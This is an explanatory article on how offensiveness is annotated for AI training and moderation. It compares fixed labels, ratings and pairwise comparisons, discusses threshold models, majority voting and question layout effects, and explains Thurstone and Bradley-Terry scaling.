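# Pairwise comparisons, ratings and fixed labels for contested judgements such as offensiveness

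## What is an annotator asked when a text may be offensive?

Offensiveness annotation means asking people whether a text is offensive, or how offensive it is, and recording their answers as data for an AI system. Developers ask people because nobody has a formula for offensiveness. Checking for rude words is not enough, because a swear word between friends may bother no one and a vicious sentence may contain no rude words. The people who answer, called annotators, are often crowd workers paid through an online platform. Language models now do some of this work.

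Annotators' answers have three main uses. Social media companies use them to train moderation classifiers, programs that flag posts for review or removal. AI developers use them to train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that further training can make high-scoring replies more likely. Both also use them to test how a finished model behaves. In all three cases the result depends on the question the annotators answered, and developers have asked it in quite different ways.

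### One comment, five questions

Suppose someone writes "You clearly didn't read the article, genius" under a news story. The comment is rude, though only mildly, and it contains no slur or swear word. An annotator might meet it in any of these forms:

| Format | What the annotator sees | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | The comment alone | Is this comment offensive? | No |
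| Ordinal rating | The comment alone | How offensive is it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? | 2 |
| Attribute comparison | The comment and "Nobody asked you" | Which of these two is more offensive? | The "genius" comment |
| Best-worst scaling | The comment, "Nobody asked you", "Thanks, that cleared it up" and "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" | Which is the most offensive, and which the least? | Most: the one about voting. Least: the thanks |
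| Preference comparison | Two chatbot replies, one of which opens with the "genius" remark | Which reply do you prefer? | Either |

One person could give every answer in the last column without contradicting themselves. With a fixed label, the annotator has to decide whether the insult is strong enough to be called "offensive", and this annotator's threshold is slightly higher than that. Fixed labels can also have more than two categories. Hate speech researchers have sorted posts into racist, sexist or neither; into hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither; and into abusive, hateful, normal or spam. An ordinal rating from 1 to 5 allows finer answers, but the annotator has to place four thresholds instead of one, and the step from 1 to 2 may differ in size from the step from 4 to 5.

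In a comparison, annotators don't have to decide how rude a comment must be to count as offensive. Somebody who finds neither comment offensive can usually still say which is ruder. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) gave this as one reason for using comparisons in *Ruddit*, a dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments. They were also worried about desensitisation. After a run of very offensive comments, an annotator may start to treat moderate ones as acceptable, and this should affect a choice between two comments less. But a comparison doesn't show whether either comment is offensive at all, because an annotator who must choose will pick one even when both are harmless.

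Comparing every pair also takes too many judgements, since six thousand comments form about 18 million pairs. Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. When an annotator picks the most and the least offensive of four comments, the two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. In the example above, only the order of "genius" and "Nobody asked you" remains unknown. For *Ruddit*, each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. Hada and colleagues turned these choices into a score for each comment between -1 and 1.

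Small differences in wording affect what such a score means. The *Ruddit* instructions explained "least offensive" as "most supportive", so kind comments are at the bottom of the scale and neutral ones are near the middle. Instructions can also name a property other than offensiveness. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) used pairs to measure bias in text, and they point out that either people or language models can compare them.

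### "More offensive" and "better" are different questions

In both the third and fifth rows of the table, the annotator sees two items and picks one, but the basis for choosing differs. In an attribute comparison the annotator judges a specified property, whereas in a preference comparison there is usually no specified property, and the annotator weighs accuracy, usefulness, length, tone and personal taste in whatever proportion seems right. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what an article says about rents. One reply insults the user and then gives the correct figure, and the other politely declines to answer. The same annotator may well judge the first reply both more offensive and better.

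LMArena, a public website for comparing language models, is the best-known source of preference comparisons. A visitor writes a prompt, receives replies from two anonymous models, and votes, without giving a reason, for one of them, for a tie, or for "both unsatisfactory". *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a release of 135,634 such votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 models.

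*EvalTree* (2025), a study of where language models are weak, looked at earlier votes from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, on pairs in which an automated moderation tool had flagged only one reply as toxic. Voters preferred the flagged reply in 50.89% of these pairs and the unflagged one in only about 28%, and the rest were ties. The unflagged reply was often a refusal, so many voters may simply have preferred an answer to a refusal. Nobody asked the voters whether they agreed with the tool's toxicity judgement. The result therefore doesn't show that they liked toxicity or failed to notice it.

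Other preference data show the opposite tendency. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that annotators were more likely to reject the more toxic reply, but the toxicity of chosen and rejected replies overlapped heavily. Offensiveness evidently influences preferences, but too weakly and inconsistently for anyone to infer from a vote whether the annotator found a reply offensive.

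Even judgements of two named properties can conflict. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harm. A model that had learned mainly from one set did much worse than chance at predicting the other. This means the two sets of answers often favoured opposite kinds of reply, as one would expect if refusing is harmless but unhelpful. So a result about how consistently people answer "which is more offensive?" gives little reason to expect the same consistency for "which reply is better?", or vice versa.

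### Recording a belief or applying a rule

Choosing a format does not settle whose idea of offensiveness the annotator should use. These ideas differ in at least three ways. First, people disagree about what counts as offensive. The *Ruddit* instructions listed hurtful sarcasm, name-calling, shows of anger and harm to a person's "self-concept", so an annotator following them could consider the "genius" comment offensive, while someone looking only for slurs and threats would not. Second, people who agree that sarcasm can be offensive may disagree about how much is acceptable. Third, they may imagine different situations. The "genius" comment may seem friendly between two regulars who tease each other daily but insulting from a stranger.

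Whether a text is offensive can depend entirely on context. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models with prompts that pair a short question with a picture. In one prompt, the user asks whether to give the pictured object, a clock, as a gift. This gift is taboo in Chinese-speaking cultures because the phrase for giving a clock sounds nearly the same as the phrase for attending a funeral. An annotator who did not know this would see no problem with the question or the picture.

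*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide in advance how to handle disagreement between annotators. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators report what they believe, so the dataset works like a survey and is partly meant to record disagreement. In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators apply one written standard whether or not they agree with it, and disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or the standard has a gap. A researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive annotation, while a platform that has to enforce its own content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

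Röttger and colleagues do not rank the two approaches, capturing a range of beliefs and encoding one belief consistently. They criticise datasets that do neither properly. Of the 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and abuse that they reviewed, two did not clearly fit either approach. Annotators for one of these had a brief definition of hate speech, but part of it depended on what the writer seemed to intend, which each annotator had to guess.

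Their experiment shows how much the instructions matter. Sixty annotators in Britain, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

- The first group answered whether they personally felt that the post was hateful, and average agreement between annotators was 73.9%.
- The second group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. Agreement rose to 93.7%.
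- The third group had the same question as the second, but only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement was 72.5%.

The first and third figures overstate how consistent people were, because most answers in those groups fell into one category and chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly two thirds. Asking the third group for an objective judgement and giving them a definition did not make them more consistent, and they seem to have fallen back on their own views. Only the long guidelines made people more consistent. An earlier set of annotators had split two to one on all 200 posts, so the gap between the groups would probably be smaller on ordinary posts. High agreement also shows only that people can follow the rule, and somebody still has to decide whether the rule draws the line in a good place.

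Both approaches have practical drawbacks. A descriptive dataset would need dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each text to represent a population, and most have three to five. An unusual opinion is also hard to tell from a careless click. Prescriptive guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn, and they are never complete. Facebook's ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

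Both "Is this offensive?" and "Which is more offensive?" can be questions about the annotator's feelings or about a policy, so the distinction doesn't depend on the format. Researchers also mix the two, sometimes without saying so. Hada and colleagues told their annotators to follow their instincts, which is descriptive. But the researchers also answered about 5% of the questions themselves, and discarded all the work of anyone who matched fewer than 70% of those answers. This removes people who click at random, and presumably also some whose instincts differ from the researchers'.

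### Two approaches from 2022

Two early chatbot training projects took opposite approaches to how much they told annotators. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to try to provoke a language model into harmful behaviour during a conversation, such as using toxic language or helping with a bank robbery. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let workers use their own intuition about what counted as "harmful", hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of checking. The first round produced about 42,000 of these comparisons.

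The researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, from a pool that covered both helpfulness and harm. They agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, which they called poor; chance would give 50%. The comparisons still went into a single *preference model*, Anthropic's name for a reward model, whose scores guided the assistant's training. In the terms of Röttger and colleagues, the question was descriptive, because workers applied their own notions of harm, but the use was prescriptive, because their answers were combined into one standard for the assistant's behaviour.

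DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked annotators about specific rules as well as their overall preferences. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) sets out 23 short rules for the chatbot Sparrow, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on stereotypes. In one task, an ordinary preference comparison, annotators picked the best of several replies. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then said whether it had. The preference answers trained one reward model to predict which reply people would prefer, and the rule answers trained another to estimate the probability that a given rule had been broken. Sparrow's training used the sum of the two.

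Annotators agreed more when the question was narrower. Glaese and colleagues had two annotators independently judge the same dialogues against specific harm rules and against one general rule, not to make statements "that could be considered harmful". Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.53 on whether any specific rule had been broken and 0.37 on whether the general rule had. However, when participants tried to provoke violations of the general rule instead, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained harms that none of the specific rules covered.

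The same project shows why a developer would want both kinds of answer. When the researchers trained the chatbot on preferences alone, people liked its replies much better, but it broke the rules more often. Even the combined method did not help with some rules, including those closest to offensiveness, which prohibit insults, stereotypes and microaggressions. Glaese and colleagues suggest two reasons related to annotation. They had gathered less data on these rules to spare the annotators distress, and many of the people who compared replies had never done the rule task, so they could pick a rule-breaking reply without knowing it.

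### Who does the judging now

In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still compared replies for helpfulness, but a language model made all the harmlessness comparisons, guided by a written list of principles. Anthropic said the model "received no human data on harmlessness".

An AI judge can work in any of the formats in the table. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions for a judge that gives a fixed label. The judge considers, among other things, whether a reply is "offensive or discriminatory", and then answers yes or no to whether it is harmful. For another task, the judge had to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, which is different from stating one's own preference.

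In their documents from 2025 and 2026, the laboratories rely heavily on written standards. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a form of safety training that aims for the most helpful reply its safety policy allows. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's tests for disallowed content mainly measure whether the model avoided output that the relevant policy forbids, which amounts to a fixed label under a prescriptive rule. Anthropic aims the later stages of training at the values in a published "constitution". It still pays people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to the September 2026 system card, the document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

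Recent descriptions of training data from Anthropic and OpenAI do not show whether AI now makes a tenth of the judgements about harm or nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning, user feedback from thumbs-up and similar buttons, and text generated by other AI models, some of them unreleased. It does not give the share of the preference data that came from people. OpenAI's August 2026 description of the training data for GPT-5.6 mentions material from users, human trainers and researchers, also without proportions.

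In *Pluralis*, three annotators who know the local language and culture judge a sample of the models' replies for safety and, separately, for cultural appropriateness. For each, they give a label, a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A majority vote decides the label, and a reviewer reconciles the severity scores. Parrish and colleagues then use these answers to train and check a group of AI judges, which can judge more replies than the annotators could.

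## What does a label or a rating record, and what does it lose?

Somebody who labels "You clearly didn't read the article, genius" as "not offensive" has formed an impression of how offensive the comment is and decided that it falls below their threshold for the label "offensive". The dataset records only the label, so people with quite different impressions can look identical in it, and people who share an impression can appear to disagree because their thresholds differ.

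*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps with a simple model. An annotator notices features of the comment, such as sarcasm or a swear word, and unconsciously gives each one a weight. The weighted features add up to the perceived strength, which is how offensive the comment seems to that person. The annotator answers "offensive" if this strength exceeds a personal threshold. The real mental process is surely messier, but the model usefully separates two kinds of disagreement. People can weigh the features differently, or they can perceive the same strength but have different thresholds.

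### Three people who perceive the same thing

Suppose perceived strength runs from 0 to 1, and the "genius" comment seems equally offensive to three annotators:

| Annotator | Perceived strength | Threshold | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.2 | Offensive |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.5 | Not offensive |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 0.6 | Not offensive |

The majority vote is "not offensive". Ana and the other two perceived exactly the same thing, but anyone looking at the three labels would probably conclude that the comment bothered only Ana.

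Now suppose that all three have a threshold of 0.5, and that they perceive strengths of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The labels and the majority are the same as before, but the comment now seems much worse to Ana than to Chloe. If only the thresholds differ, clearer instructions from the developer about where to draw the line may be enough. If the perceived strengths differ, the developer needs to find out what Ana noticed that Chloe didn't, or why something they both noticed mattered more to Ana.

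One of the annotators may also have been tired and clicked the wrong button. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing circumstances such as fatigue or noise. They also point out that what counts as an error depends on what one takes the truth to be. At least one of the three annotators is wrong if each comment has a single correct label, but all three may be right if the truth can differ from person to person.

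Collecting more labels for the same comment doesn't separate how offensive people find it from their threshold for calling something offensive. A label records only whether the first is above the second, so raising both by the same amount would leave the label unchanged. It helps more to have the same people judge many of the same comments. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, with 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 annotators. Each annotator answered ten questions about each of 26 comments, six of which came from a reference set used throughout the project. These overlaps linked all the annotators into one network, which let the researchers estimate how hateful each comment was and, separately, how readily each annotator gave high ratings. Both sets of estimates had a reliability of 0.94, where 1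 would be perfect.

In this approach, a strict annotator and a lenient one should rate the same comment differently, but as Kennedy and colleagues note, each should be consistent. The method gives each annotator only one number, which can describe someone who is stricter about everything but not someone who hates sarcasm and doesn't mind swearing. It also can't distinguish a person with low thresholds from a person to whom every comment seems worse, since both would give the same answers.

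### A rating has several thresholds

The four thresholds of a 5-point rating, one between each pair of neighbouring numbers, work in the same way. Statisticians describe such ratings with an *ordered* or *cumulative link* model, which Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain in a tutorial for psychologists. In plain notation:

P(rating = k) = F(t_k − s) − F(t_(k−1) − s)

Here s is the average perceived strength of the comment, and t_k is the threshold between rating k and the next one up. Individual perceptions vary around s, and F(x) is the chance that a perception exceeds s by no more than x. The formula therefore takes the chance that the perceived strength is below the upper threshold and subtracts the chance that it is below the lower one. The lowest rating has no lower threshold, so the second term is 0. The highest has no upper threshold, so the first term is 1. A fixed label with two categories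 has a single threshold t, and the chance of "offensive" is 1 − F(t − s).

In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre, the second answer lies between thresholds of −1 and 1. If perceptions follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 84% are below the upper threshold and 16% are below the lower, so 68% of people should choose the second answer. If the average rises to 1, the share choosing the second answer falls to about 48%, because half of perceptions are now above the upper threshold.

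The model doesn't require the thresholds to be evenly spaced. Suppose an annotator's four thresholds are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Comments with strengths of 0.05 and 0.35 get ratings of 1 and 4, while comments with strengths of 0.35 and 0.85 both get a 4, even though the second pair differs more in strength.

Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, simulated how the same underlying values turn into ratings under five patterns of thresholds: evenly spaced, biased to the left, biased to the right, favouring the edges and favouring the centre. An underlying value of 2.5 became a rating of 3, 4 or 5, depending on the pattern.

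Researchers usually average the ratings for each item. Taylor and colleagues accept that averages can put items in the right order, but the distances between the averages may be wrong. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the annotators rate a comment 1 and half rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as for a comment that everybody finds moderately rude. Taylor and colleagues found examples in ratings of how masculine or feminine English words seem, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Bridegroom" and "name" both averaged about 4, but people agreed that "name" was neutral and disagreed about "bridegroom", which refers to a man and contains the word "bride".

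Even a split between 1s and 5s doesn't prove that people hold two opposed views. If the ratings 2, 3 and 4 cover only a narrow range of perceived strength, small differences between people will put their answers at opposite ends of the scale.

Treating ratings as ordinary numbers can cause more serious mistakes when researchers compare groups. Bürkner and Vuorre, summarising Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, say the distortion can even reverse the apparent difference between two groups. Liddell and Kruschke say there is no sure way to detect the distortion while still treating ratings as ordinary numbers. Both pairs recommend ordered models instead. Whether groups of people actually place their thresholds differently is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

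A rating still keeps more information than a label does. A developer who has ratings from 1 to 5 can decide later that 3 and above counts as offensive, and change that cut-off if it works poorly. With yes-or-no labels, each annotator has already applied their own cut-off, and the developer can't change it afterwards.

### What a majority vote throws away

Most datasets give each item one final label, usually chosen by majority vote. If three annotators split two to one, a third of the answers are lost. With larger panels the loss can approach half. Narimanzadeh and colleagues stress that the lost answers always come from whoever held the less popular view, so the loss is not random. In the example above, Ana's low threshold would repeatedly put her in the minority, and a dataset of final labels would contain little trace of her judgements. The final label also doesn't show whether the vote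 was unanimous or two to one.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the effect of majority voting on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the dataset includes each worker's label. The workers disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. They also disagreed about 950 of the test posts, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they chose only "hate speech" and "offensive", so all three agreed that something was wrong with the post but disagreed about whether it amounted to hate.

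Muhumuza and colleagues read this as a sign that people have different thresholds for hate. 42.6% is a large share for one kind of split, but in the other 57.4% at least one worker chose "normal", so most of the disagreement was about something else. Posts with the final label "offensive" were the most contested, at 67.9%, compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal posts. We would expect this under the threshold model if the three labels lie on a single scale, because "offensive" is in the middle, with a threshold on each side.

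The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which gave the researchers a way to check for careless reading. They compared pairs of workers in which one had labelled a post "hate speech" and the other had labelled the same post "offensive". In 58.2% of these pairs, the words highlighted by both workers made up more than half of the words highlighted by either. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. It therefore seems unlikely that misreading caused most of these disagreements. But two people can highlight the same slur and still differ about how bad it is, so the overlap can't show whether they perceived different strengths or applied different thresholds. With only three workers per post, as the researchers acknowledge, it can't rule out ordinary noise either.

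The majority labels affected the models trained on them. The researchers used these labels to train a classifier based on BERT, an older language model. It was right about 80% of the time on posts where the workers had agreed and 58% of the time where they had disagreed. When it was wrong about a post on the border between hate and offence, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 71%. Training it on the proportions of votes instead lowered this probability to 65%. A third version had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and averaging those outputs lowered the probability to 49.5%.

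Some of that last drop is arithmetic, because an average over outputs that disagree is less confident than the outputs themselves. The third version was also slightly less accurate on contested posts. "Wrong" here means only that the classifier disagreed with the majority, and on a post where the workers split two to one, it may have agreed with the third worker. Still, a moderator who sees 71% cannot tell that the workers who labelled the post were divided.

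Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement. Under the threshold model, disagreements should become smaller, since a 3 and a 4 are closer than two opposite labels. But annotators might give identical answers less often, because they would have more thresholds to differ over.

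### The form of the question moves the labels

So far a threshold has looked like something an annotator brings to the task. The task itself can also move it. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of one task. All five covered the same 3,000 Twitter posts, with the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and three people judged each post in each version. Only the layout and order of the questions differed:

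| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each post, hate speech first and offensive language on the next screen | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each post, offensive language first and hate speech on the next screen | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Up to 50 posts for hate speech, then the same posts for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
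| Up to 50 posts for offensive language, then the same posts for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators applied the fewest labels of either kind when both questions appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators applied each label most often when they checked a whole batch of posts for it before doing anything else. The experiment doesn't show why. They may have tired during the second batch, or they may have settled for good-enough answers to save effort, as survey researchers have long known people do.

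Labels for individual posts also differed between versions. Agreement between the versions' majority labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement comes from asking different people, since two groups of three would not agree perfectly even if they saw the same screen. The overall percentages are better evidence that layout matters, because each is based on about 9,000 judgements.

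*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same 3,000 posts, using 12 task designs. The models included GPT-5.4 and several from the Llama and Mistral families, but none from Anthropic or Google. The designs varied in whether the models judged hate speech and offensive language together (in either order) or separately, whether they saw posts one at a time or six at a time, and whether they had to state how confident they were. Each model ran three times on each design.

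When a model repeated the same design, it nearly always gave the same labels, with a median kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91. When the design changed and the model stayed the same, the median fell to 0.76. Random variation between runs explains little of this drop, because the researchers compared each model's most common answer over its three runs. Across all the combinations, the share of posts labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

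The models were more sensitive to the design than people were. For a fairer comparison, Reiter and colleagues excluded the designs that asked for confidence, since nobody had asked the human annotators for it. Across the remaining designs, the models' standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people. The human and machine versions were not identical, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

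A layout that works for people may not work for a model. Asking both questions together lowered the share of posts called offensive by about 6 percentage points among people but raised it by almost 3 points among models. Asking for a confidence score also raised the share called offensive, by 2.3 points. A company that runs its AI judge twice with the same layout and gets the same answers has therefore learned little about whether those answers depend on the layout.

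Another choice is whether to ask about a fact or a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms*, by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, found that people label the same items differently when asked "Does this comment contain an insult?" than when asked "Does this comment break our rule against insults?" According to MIT's *Study*, a summary of this research, models that learn from the factual answers often judge rule violations more harshly than people would. This may be because people who know they are judging a violation allow for things that a checklist of features leaves out. For example, the "genius" comment contains an insult, but many people would hesitate to say that it breaks a rule.

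### The case for a fixed rule

Fixed labels are still useful because a platform eventually has to keep a comment or remove it. A company can publish a rule for that decision and apply it to everyone. If it does this well, the outcome won't depend on which moderator was working that day. A person whose comment is removed can also appeal by arguing that the rule doesn't cover it or that a moderator misread it. It is much harder to appeal against a score of 0.4, or against a finding that most people thought another comment was less offensive.

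*Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that whether a statement is hate speech depends on the culture at a given time, not on individual feeling, because racism, sexism and similar prejudices depend on stereotypes that whole societies share. The paper treats offence as personal, since only the annotator can know how offended they are. It cites the European Institute for Gender Equality, which defines sexism by the presence of a gender stereotype, whether or not anybody takes offence. By that definition, "Women need to be protected" is sexist even if it offends few people.

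If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, it is a mistake to put normal, offensive and hateful on a single scale, because a statement can be hateful without offending its readers, or offensive without being hateful. It would also be a mistake to treat every answer to "Is this sexist?" as equally valid. They think many people fail to recognise prejudice they have never experienced, and cite earlier research in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. This gives them a reason to distrust majority votes, since the annotators who recognise the prejudice may be outnumbered.

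They recommend labelling hate and offence separately, and asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group instead of whether it is hateful. They would also recruit people with relevant expertise or experience, and let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge an item. The stereotype question seems clearer than the usual one, but annotators would need further instructions for texts that refer to a stereotype in order to reject it, such as "It's nonsense that women can't drive."

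Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that social norms are unclear in borderline cases, and that researchers often work with borderline texts. They also accept that it may be impossible to recruit people who can recognise every kind of prejudice, or even to know who they would be, and that belonging to the targeted group is not always enough. A complete and unambiguous set of categories, they acknowledge, may be impossible too. Their main distinction still stands, because "Does this rest on a stereotype?" and "Does this upset you?" are clearly different questions. But the concessions weaken the suggestion that the first has a definite answer for every text.

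### Somebody still has to interpret the rule

People who prefer descriptive annotation, which records what annotators themselves believe, reply that a written rule sets a common threshold but describes it in words such as "hostile" or "degrading", and readers have different thresholds for those words too. Detailed guidelines do help, as the experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. The law has run into the same difficulty. Narimanzadeh and colleagues recall that in 1957 the US Supreme Court defined obscenity by how an "average person" would apply "contemporary community standards". Nobody can apply that fixed rule without some idea of what the community thinks.

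Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure how ambiguous a rule is. They ask a varied group of raters whether the rule permits a specific case and whether it prohibits it. They score each rater's pair of answers as 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited or 0.5 for unclear. If p is the average of these scores, the disagreement on that case is 4p(1 − p), and the rule's score is the average disagreement across all the cases.

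Suppose a university promises a "welcoming environment", and ten raters consider whether that promise permits the "genius" comment in a class forum. If they split evenly, the score for this case is 1, the maximum. If nine say yes and one says no, it is 0.36. The score is also 1 if all ten are unsure, which is reasonable, because a rule that nobody can apply is no clearer than one that people apply in opposite ways. The scores depend on the cases and raters, so they can only be used to compare rules tested on the same cases with the same raters.

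Lawmakers sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose, because people who disagree about the details may still vote for it. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in two large public discussions, using language models as the raters, and found no sign that more ambiguous statements got broader support.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares the written principles that guide AI training with laws. An instruction to "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and a model may switch between these readings from case to case. Courts have the same problem, but they limit it because higher courts review decisions and judges generally have to follow earlier rulings. The researchers found nothing comparable in methods such as Constitutional AI.

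Rewriting rules that a panel of AI judges had interpreted differently made the panel significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations, and so did telling the judges which method of interpretation to use. This partly supports the defenders of fixed rules, since it shows that better drafting can reduce disagreement. But the judges were all language models, and people affected by a rule might read it differently.

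Appeals and precedents also require a record of the reasons for each decision, which annotation projects seldom keep. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually consult the guidelines but record only a label, so nobody can later tell which guideline they relied on. The paper proposes recording the relevant guidelines with each label. Someone appealing a decision could then see which guideline the annotator cited, although annotators may still choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

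## How do comparisons become a scale of offensiveness?

If a developer had asked Ana, Ben and Chloe whether the "genius" comment was more offensive than "Nobody asked you", their different thresholds would not have mattered. But each answer ranks only two comments, so a developer has to combine thousands of answers to give every comment a score.

### Distances come from disagreement

If everyone always says that B is worse than A and C is worse than B, the order is clear, but C could be slightly or vastly worse than B. The distances between items can be estimated only when the answers vary.

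The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a method on this idea in 1927. Suppose 90% of people consider crime A worse than crime B, and 55% consider B worse than C. Thurstone argued in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* that A and B must then be further apart in seriousness than B and C. He tried out the method by giving 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, guessing when the two seemed equal.

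Turning percentages into distances requires explaining why answers vary. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of the same thing fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a normal curve. These fluctuations often reverse the order of two offences that are close together, but seldom of two that are far apart. In the simplest version, where impressions of every offence fluctuate equally, the distance between two offences is proportional to the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the percentage on a normal curve. That number is 0 for a 50% split, 0.67 for 75% and 1.28 for 90%.

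Thurstone checked the scale by working backwards from scores to percentages. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56, a difference of 0.71. Thurstone estimated the standard deviation of that difference at about 0.75, so the two offences were 0.94 standard deviations apart, and 83% of students should have considered seduction worse. The actual figure was 82%. Some other pairs were off by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points. Because the scale was built from the same answers, the check tested whether those answers were consistent with each other, not whether the scale could predict new ones.

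The scale can rank two offences in the opposite order from a direct vote between them. Most students (56%) judged homicide worse than rape, but rape received the higher score because of how each compared with the other offences. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might just be noise.

Two of Thurstone's assumptions could easily fail for offensive comments: that the group is not "split in some curious way", and that all impressions fluctuate equally. Suppose half the annotators mind only swearing and the other half mind only sarcasm. If a comment full of swearing is compared with a sarcastic one, each will win half the time, so they will get the same score, as if nobody could tell them apart. For the second assumption, Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which people prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, but the distance from B to C is one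 and a half times the distance from A to B because impressions of C vary more. Impressions of a comment such as "Nice work", which may or may not be sarcastic, probably vary more than impressions of a plain insult.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most researchers now use a slightly different curve. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo described it in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. In this model, each comment i has a score s_i, and the chance that it beats comment j is:

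P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Here "beats" means that an annotator picks i as the more offensive of the two. Another way to write the model is that the difference between the scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds:

s_i − s_j = ln(P / (1 − P))

If B beats A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so B's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, above A's. If C also beats B 75% of the time, C's score is another 1.10 higher. The gap between C and A is therefore 2 × ln 3 = ln 9, or about 2.20. That gives odds of 9 to 1, so C should beat A 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Thurstone's normal curve would give 91%. Hamilton and colleagues say the two models usually produce very similar results.

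Real answers rarely fit a set of scores exactly. Suppose 100 people judge each pair, and B beats A 75 times, C beats B 75 times, and C beats A 84 times instead of 90. No set of scores matches all three results. The usual method, *maximum likelihood*, finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Here they are about −0.95 for A, 0 for B and 0.95 for C, which predict 72 wins for B over A, 72 for C over B and 87 for C over A. Each comment's predicted total then matches its actual total. For example, C has 72 + 87 = 159 predicted wins and 75 + 84 = 159 actual wins.

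The method can't give a comment a finite score if it wins every comparison, because a higher score always fits the answers better. Hamilton and colleagues explain that every item gets a finite score only if there is no way to divide the items into two groups so that no item in one group ever beats an item in the other. Haak and Schaer add a tiny constant to their calculation to keep it stable when comparisons are sparse.

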